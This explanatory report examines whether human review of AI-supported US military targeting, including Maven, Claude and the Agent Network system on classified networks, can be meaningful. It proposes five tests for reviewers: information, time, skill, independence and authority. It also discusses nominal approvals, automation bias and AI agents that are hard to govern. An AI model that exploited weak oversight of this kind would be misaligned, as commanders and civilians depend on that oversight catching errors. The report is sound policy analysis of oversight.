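# Can meaningful human oversight of AI-supported intelligence analysis and targeting work on classified networks?

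## How is AI used in intelligence analysis and targeting, and what is a classified network?

Intelligence analysis turns raw material, such as satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted calls, into judgments a commander can act on. Targeting means choosing what to strike and with what. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for both. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings in video, ranking software proposes which aircraft could attack them, and since late 2024 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have helped American analysts work through secret material. These are decision support systems, meaning that they gather, rank or recommend, and a person makes the formal decision. The American case is the best documented, because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025)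 has released its targeting doctrine and its officials discuss their software in public.

### One target, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all US forces, sets out the American procedure. It predates the language models, so this report relies on later accounts for AI's current role. The fullest is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study of the Pentagon's main targeting software by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

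Suppose the target is a warehouse that may hold missile fuel. The first step is collection, in which staff officers called collection managers direct satellites, drones and listening equipment toward the places that interest the commander. These sensors collect far more than people can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's images. Software helps by combining the feeds on one screen. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's AI program for such work, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it.

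The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a military object. Other models look for patterns in signals and radar data. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

If the warehouse seems worth pursuing, a targeteer (a specialist in developing targets) opens an electronic target folder for it, with a unique identifier in a national database. The folder holds the intelligence, the plans and the legal notes. Once it meets a set standard, the warehouse moves onto a list of candidate targets. A language model can help fill the folder by summarizing documents and looking for patterns across thousands of earlier detections.

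Two checks with similar names follow. The first, vetting, tests whether the intelligence is accurate, such as whether a building is what the folder describes. Intelligence agencies beyond the commander's own staff give their view. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional, and a commander asks for it where the risk of a mistaken description is high or where civilians may also use the site. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. Many targets therefore never go through the step most likely to expose a wrong label from a machine.

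Validation tests the strike itself. A board decides whether attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Military lawyers advise. The warehouse then goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some forms of attack are off limits. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. CSIS describes no AI tool that makes this legal judgment, though the board may well read a folder that software helped to write. (Maven's users also "validate" detections, but that is a much smaller act: they confirm that the thing in the yellow box is, say, a truck.)

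Specialists now work out which weapon would work against the target, and trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and nearby buildings. They use computer models of weapon effects that long predate the current AI. In the newer software, an algorithm also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for the strike. The Joint Chiefs do not allow decisions to be based on numbers alone, and if the expected harm passes a threshold, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

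The joint force commander, or someone to whom the commander delegates approval, accepts, amends or rejects a prioritized list that includes the warehouse as a single line. Orders then go to a unit, whose crew must identify the target again before firing and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be no longer lawful. Afterwards, analysts study new imagery to judge whether the weapon hit, what else it damaged and whether to recommend a second strike. AI can label these images too, as it did the earlier ones.

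The warehouse is a planned target, and the military calls this slower route deliberate targeting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the traditional timetable for planning a day's air sorties at 72 hours. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher on a road. People therefore have the least time to check the newest detections. Staff compress the procedure into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and they validate the target and estimate civilian harm during the "target" step. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that the folder may hold less detail. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may find a target and fire on it after "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

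None of this requires an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles an area and dives on any radar it detects. A program that gives an officer a ranked list doesn't meet that definition, and in 2018 the Joint Chiefs classed targeting automation as "decision support technology" and warned against relying on it for expertise. The distinction is less clear in practice. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control discussed two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly generate long target lists for a human operator to approve. Asaro argued that such a system has in essence automated the targeting, even though it falls outside the strict definition. Whether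 that is fair depends on how much people check the targets before a strike, which Asaro treats as a separate question.

### The Maven Smart System

Most American AI-supported intelligence analysis and targeting now runs through the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's budget. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, were already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

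A Maven user works from a map. At Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detection, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, sends the order and watches the result. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs noted that no single tool automated the whole targeting process. In 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described going from detection to action "all from one system", whereas staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

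There is strong evidence that Maven speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the original. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces computer-vision models for Maven, said those models had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it a further five times faster. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigor, but it cites only measures of pace, staffing or volume and gives no error rate.

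The language model in Maven has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Palantir connects it to Maven through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Analysts can ask Claude questions in ordinary English, and can have it assess an adversary's intentions, suggest courses of action, or analyze documents they upload. They can also build small assistants for particular tasks.

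In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* described a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the underlying technology. The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, which makes it a decision support system. In the Maven demonstrations, a person picks out a detection and then asks for options, whereas Agent Network can present options before anyone asks.

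How well Agent Network performs is unknown. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had not commented on their status. Supervision is also a concern. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defense intelligence security official from outside the program called tracking the performance of every agent across the department a major challenge and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

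### Classified networks and the companies on them

Maven handles secret intelligence, so it runs on classified networks, which are government computer networks for secret data that are kept separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances. The US military's two main ones are SIPRNet, which carries material up to the secret level, and JWICS, which carries top secret material. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, likens them to a classified version of the civilian internet, with their own web pages and email.

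Commercial AI needs large data centers, and the Pentagon sorts the cloud services it rents into tiers called Impact Levels. The *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets the rules for most of them. It comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks. Impact Level 6 is for information up to secret. The provider must dedicate all the infrastructure for this level to government use and separate it from the rest of its business, and users reach it through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. The guide doesn't cover the tier above, semi-officially called Impact Level 7, which holds top secret and other highly sensitive data. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that over 1.3 million Pentagon personnel have used, runs at Level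 5, which is unclassified.

Four parties are involved in the use of any AI model on a classified network. The developer trains the model, a cloud provider owns the machines it runs on, an integrator builds it into a working system, and a military user asks it questions and acts on the answers. When Palantir announced in November 2024 that Claude was available for defense and intelligence work, Anthropic was the developer, Amazon Web Services the cloud provider and Palantir the integrator, with an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model on classified systems. An officer at Central Command uses Claude through Palantir's software and doesn't need to deal with Anthropic.

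For more than a year, Anthropic was the only company in this position. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. The eight companies do different jobs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, distinguished infrastructure companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, from the firms that make models.

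An agreement also does not mean that a system is working yet. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026) that some of the companies were still finalizing details, and the announcements gave no dates or sums. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear whether all eight had authorization to operate on the networks. CSIS could not establish which of the new models, if any, would reach Maven.

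### How much the military uses it

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That count covers everyone with access, including staff at the National Guard Bureau, and doesn't show how many people review or approve targets.

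Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, during which a strike hit a school at Minab. Two figures from that campaign appear in almost every discussion of military AI, but sources differ on what each one counts. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in that time. In CSIS's account, the software may have done little more than manage targets that people had already chosen, whereas in Kane and Chaudhry's it proposed them. Their comparisons with earlier wars also differ. CSIS says the pace was ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

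The other figure is 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley gave it as the number of targets Maven helped to strike, but Kane and Chaudhry give it as the number of strikes. The two numbers would differ if some targets were struck more than once.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one about every four minutes. Those intervals don't show how long a person spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and combatant commands keep target folders ready for wars they may have to fight. A strike on the first morning can rest on months of earlier work. Judging the care behind the strikes from their pace would require knowing how many targets were planned, how many turned up during the operation, and how many people reviewed each kind. Neither the officials whom Harper quotes nor the two outside accounts give those numbers.

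## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "meaningful" oversight mean?

Officials and critics usually describe a human reviewer's role as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless they stop it. If the person does nothing, a strike goes ahead only in the second case. Neither phrase specifies what the person knows about the target or how long they have to look at it. Counting reviewers would not show how carefully they checked a target either, and a reviewer may have no way of noticing a mistake. Critics of autonomous weapons added the word "meaningful" to address what the two phrases leave out.

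### From undersea robots to autonomous weapons

The term "loop" comes from engineering, where a control loop is a cycle like a thermostat's: it measures a room's temperature, turns the heating up or down and measures again. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation became a standard reference.

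In 1983 the US National Research Council brought nine specialists together to discuss what engineers called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports the workshop's definition, in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it and occasionally adjust it, while the computer "itself closes a control loop" through its own sensors and machinery. Nuclear plants and modern aircraft already worked this way. The workshop also recognized a looser form, in which the computer combines complex data for display and works out detailed actions from the operator's commands, much as a knowledgeable staff member would. Maven is closer to this form. The specialists admitted to being "neophytes" at designing systems that a person "nominally directs and oversees".

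A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Approving a finished recommendation is a small part of supervision.

The US Air Force applied the vocabulary to drones in 2009, when people still controlled every American drone strike. Its *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used the phrases to classify weapons for a campaign to ban autonomous ones. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire without a command, but under an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop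 weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban out-of-the-loop weapons, and it included some on-the-loop weapons in that group because their supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent.

Human Rights Watch describes two air defense systems whose operators have no time to think, though one operator is in the loop and the other is on it. C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to one account that Human Rights Watch quotes, its operator has half a second to use a veto. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to give the command to fire. On these descriptions, the Israeli operator is in the loop and the American operator is on it.

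The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", uses different labels. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive's term for an on-the-loop weapon is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which it treats as one kind of autonomous weapon.

### Why the loop fits decision support badly

"In the loop" and "on the loop" suit machines that take actions themselves. With decision support, a person formally makes the decision, so a human is always in the loop. An official who says that Maven keeps a human in the loop therefore adds nothing to the statement that Maven is decision support. The phrase would apply equally to an officer who spends an hour on the folder for the possible missile-fuel warehouse described earlier and to one who clicks "approve" on forty such folders without opening them.

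*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much decision support software can do before a person clicks to approve an action. The paper uses the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions, which has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The software sifts raw intelligence and assembles it into a picture of the situation, which covers the first two steps. It can then generate and rank courses of action, which shapes the third, so it can influence every step before the act. The paper lists the loss of meaningful control among the concerns about such systems. It also argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often fails to apply to another, and the loop vocabulary supports that argument.

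People can also approve or reject only what the software shows them. If a language model summarizes forty reports on the warehouse and leaves out the one that mentions families living next door, nobody gets a chance to reject the omission. The same is true of a building that the software never flags. People probably don't approve each search by a system such as Agent Network either, since its AI agents scan intelligence continuously. A person could therefore be in the loop for a strike without overseeing much of the intelligence work behind it.

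### What "meaningful" adds

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, however, described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. *Killer Robots*, a 2013 paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that the minister's promise needed more detail. Somebody sets the parameters of every weapon's mission, so there is always human control in the weakest sense. The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

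Article 36 named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why a person or system has suggested this particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Decision support easily meets the requirement of a positive action, but the requirement for reasons is much harder to meet, since a ranked list can reach an officer with no reasons attached. Two years later Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

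No theory of control connected these requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from the philosophy of free will, which asks when people are responsible for what they do. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the morally important part, or may know too little to do more than push a button when a light comes on. They then propose two conditions that must both be met for control.

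Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They explain responding to facts with the help of the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. An officer's method for judging whether children are present at a target tracks the truth if it would lead the officer to believe children were there if they were, and would not if they weren't. Being right on one occasion doesn't meet this standard. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and it was using the snow to classify the photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

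The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without bad faith, in a case in which the programmers know the system's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. A classified network is prone to this split because the developer knows most about the model's weaknesses, while the officer answers for the strike.

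Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that careful planning can keep a weapon under control even when nobody supervises the final stage, though they doubt that today's procedures and training are good enough. Peter Asaro, the critic of Lavender and Gospel, has argued instead that someone must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also separate control from good conduct. On their theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

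### What the overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the overseer rather than the system. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections as a matter of course.
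- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

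On Sterz and colleagues' account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An officer who lacks the facts or the power to act is therefore both a poor safeguard and a poor person to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, suggests that people in that position feel the same way. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone's crash. These feelings don't show how many errors either group would catch, but they matter for tracing, which needs somebody who regards the outcome as their own.

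The most recent attempt to put such conditions into practice, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, with assigned and trained people, and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It splits the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if signs of trouble are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Intervening depends on whether the overseer is able to act, which includes having permission and being willing, and on whether a workable action exists at that moment.

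Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers check single outputs, systemic overseers look at results in bulk and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. In targeting, the officer who reviews the warehouse works in the first layer. Staff who measure how often Maven's models mislabel buildings would belong to the second, and inspectors to the third. An officer who sees one warehouse at a time can't discover that the software gets one in ten wrong, so some of what the officer needs to know must come from the other layers.

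### Five tests

These accounts overlap a good deal, and five questions about a reviewer cover most of what they require.

| Test | Question | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the reviewer see the evidence for and against the recommendation, and why the software made it? | Article 36's demand for reasons; epistemic access |
| Time | Does the reviewer have enough undistracted time to examine that evidence? | Epistemic access; self-control |
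| Skill | Could the reviewer recognize an error in this material, and does the reviewer know how the software tends to fail? | Tracing; noticing and reading signs of trouble |
| Independence | Can the reviewer check the recommendation against something other than the software's own output and data? | Tracking |
| Authority | Can the reviewer stop or change the outcome without paying a price for it? | Causal power; fitting intentions |

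Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer passes all five tests. Strength in one rarely makes up for failure in another, since an expert analyst with no evidence to read can do no better than a novice. The tests do not cover reviewers who want the system to do harm. Sterz and colleagues include that possibility under intentions, but armed forces had the problem of choosing trustworthy staff long before AI.

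### Four officers and a warehouse

Four invented cases show how the tests work. In each, software has recommended a strike on the warehouse, and an officer must approve it before it goes ahead. Each officer passes every test unless otherwise stated.

Suppose first that the officer sees only the software's score, which is 91 percent confidence that the building holds missile fuel. The officer has all afternoon, twenty years of experience and full power to refuse, but these don't help without evidence to examine. The officer could reject every target that scores below 95, but the software could apply that rule without an officer. The officer lacks information, and also lacks independence because the score is the software's own output. A score can still be useful beside the evidence, as a hint about where to look hardest, although Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of showing confidence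 scores as inconsistent.

If the officer has the satellite pictures, the intercepted calls and the legal notes but only 30 seconds, the officer will read very little of them, even though they may contain everything needed to find a mistake. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild version of this problem. Computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

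Half a minute is sometimes long enough. Sterz and colleagues accept that a factory worker who sees a robot about to hit someone and presses a stop button in a split second is exercising real oversight. That danger is easy to see, whereas finding an error in a target folder usually requires reading. Thirty seconds might still be enough if colleagues had already spent days on the folder and the officer only had to confirm that nothing had changed since. How much time a reviewer needs therefore depends on what their own check is supposed to catch.

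A third officer has the whole afternoon and can open any record in the database that the software used, but has no other source. The database lists the building as a fuel depot, but a charity turned it into a food store two years ago. The officer reads the same outdated entry the software used, finds that it matches the recommendation, and approves the strike with more confidence than before. By Nozick's standard this check doesn't track the truth, because the officer would believe the building held fuel whether or not it did. The check can catch errors the software introduced, such as a bad summary or a mistyped coordinate, but catching an error in the database itself takes a fresh image, a report from someone on the ground or an analyst with separate data.

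An officer's judgment can also lack independence for psychological reasons. People who see a machine's estimate before they form a view tend to notice the facts that agree with it, which can lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Sterz and colleagues discuss a remedy in which reviewers reach their own judgment before seeing the output. That would help an officer who has good separate sources, but it would not correct the old entry in the database.

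The last officer has good sources, plenty of time and the formal right to object, but superiors record every delay and mark the officer down for it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from a real option that is merely unattractive. By that distinction the officer still has causal power, because stopping the strike remains a real option. The penalty weakens the officer's intention instead. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying the objection. Gaube and colleagues also warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Under such pressure the officer will probably object when certain and keep quiet when in doubt, even though a reviewer often has only doubt to go on. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) considers the heavier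 pressure of threats, and argues that a threatened overseer also loses self-control because someone else is now steering the overseer's actions.

All four officers are in the loop, and a log of approvals would look the same for each, but the remedies are quite different. Better training, a common response to worries about AI, would not help any of them much because they already have the skill.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

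Critics of the word "meaningful" have a fair case. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun using Article 36's phrase without its ending, "over individual attacks". Some might then mean control over a weapon system, others over its critical functions and others over each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that policymakers lacked a detailed theory of what "meaningful" meant and so could not derive specific rules from it. Even Sterz and colleagues' definitions rest on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", so an armed force could adopt all this language without changing its practices.

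Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is deliberate. Overseeing a factory robot requires different kinds of knowledge and power from overseeing a university admissions program, and oversight comes in degrees, so a single fixed threshold would be wrong in almost every setting. That defends the general definition but does little to help someone judge a particular targeting cell. A better answer to the charge of vagueness is that each of the five tests concerns something an examiner can measure.

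To check whether the officer had the necessary information, the examiner can compare what was on the officer's screen with a list of the facts the decision depended on. Time stamps show how long each folder stayed open. To test independence, the examiner can count how often reviewers consulted a source that the software had not used, or have some of them judge a case before they see the recommendation. To test authority, the examiner can look at what happened to past objections and to the people who made them.

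Measuring a reviewer's skill requires an experiment. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, so an examiner should count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose an examiner mixes 20 faulty folders with 180 sound ones. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the faulty folders and 18 of the sound ones has caught 75 percent of the errors, with a 10 percent false alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects 2 faulty folders and 18 sound ones has rejected 10 percent of each, which is what random rejection would produce. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both measures. Without the planted errors, nobody could tell whether a unit that never rejects a target has excellent software or inattentive officers.

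Some of these measures are easy to game, since a folder can stay open while the officer isn't reading it. They also don't settle how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues call that an open and important question but don't answer it, and the answer for a rocket seconds from hitting a base will differ from the answer for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years. Still, asking whether 30 seconds is enough for a planned strike is far more specific than asking whether a human was in the loop. Debating that requires the time stamps, which are also secret on a classified network.

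## Which rules require human judgment, and who answers for a mistake?

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment in the use of force covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets. Other rules, above all the laws of war, do cover such software, but they don't specify how much a reviewer must know or how long a review should take. This lack of detail makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible when a strike hits the wrong building.

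### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The directive permits autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve each one before development and again before troops receive it. Some defensive weapons, such as a supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base, are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

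Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may accurately describe how American forces have operated so far, but the directive doesn't require them to keep a human in the loop.

The directive is fairly demanding for the weapons it covers. Testers must try each weapon against an adversary using realistic countermeasures. The displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. These requirements help with two of the five tests of meaningful oversight, information and skill. The directive does not address how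 long a review should last, whether to check a target against a second source, or how to protect an operator who objects.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology. But when the word appeared in a Senate bill, a critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that leaving it undefined was a "loophole" likely to make the bill meaningless. Some flexibility is reasonable in a rule that covers both missile defenses and attack drones, but under this wording no review, however cursory, clearly breaks the rule.

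The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and for a system like Maven, this exclusion matters more than the wording of the standard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it leaves decision support systems outside the directive, even though they now shape lethal decisions.

The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to their operators and rank the targets already selected. Because of the exclusion, the directive applies when a drone's own software does this, but apparently not when a program on a headquarters server does it and passes the result to a drone crew. Just Security also finds it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, a description that fits Agent Network.

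CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it would also cover a lot of software whose work is mostly harmless. Maven displays maps and summarizes documents as well as ranking weapons, and its makers can change it far more often than they could change a missile. Rules for decision support would probably have to apply to particular functions, such as nominating a target, rather than to the whole product.

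### The "any lawful use" rule and Memorandum 11

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Until then, a developer's usage policy could prohibit uses that the law allowed. Anthropic's policy prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company's refusal to drop those limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

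The argument for the new rule is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a commander can't plan around a supplier's list of exceptions. The argument against it is that suppliers' usage policies set a limit that didn't depend on the Pentagon's own reading of the law. The rule doesn't weaken any legal duty to check a target, but it leaves the Pentagon's lawyers as the main judges of what "lawful" requires, and they work for the organization they are judging.

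President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and rescinded the accompanying guidance. Memorandum 11 is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt, including decision support. It also requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system that troops depend on.

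The memorandum requires all of this AI to be designed to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. This could be a strong requirement, because a targeting system's outcomes include what its users hit. Monitoring Maven's outcomes would involve counting how many of the buildings it labelled as military turned out to be something else. But the memorandum doesn't assign that job to anyone in particular, and a system could meet the requirement without anyone monitoring it.

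Memorandum 11's section on accountability is narrower than the administration's summary suggests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, released the same day, describes accountability as a central pillar and traces a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier. Under the memorandum itself, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for specific obligations: no censorship, no ideological bias, no unlawful surveillance, and respect for civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The list does not include mistaken strikes abroad. Commanders may still answer for those under military law, but the memorandum adds no further accountability. Even on the subjects the memorandum does list, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC,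 calls its assurances "lip service".

The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. By the same date, a committee on national security systems and the White House budget office were to jointly issue a policy governing AI on those systems. A classified annex was also due then. The governance policy may matter more for targeting software than the new directive, since it would apply to AI on classified networks whether or not the AI was part of a weapon. Under the memorandum, the policy should follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep a human overseeing it.

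Neither the new directive nor the governance policy seems to have been published by early December 2026. Either may still exist, because the memorandum orders officials to issue both documents but doesn't require their publication. The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive were public, so a secret successor would depart from past practice. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the revision, and had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him.

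### The Senate's proposals

Congress tried to go further on June 10, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, with rules for both autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the language came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

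The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and stop it or take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each target selected, and a central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

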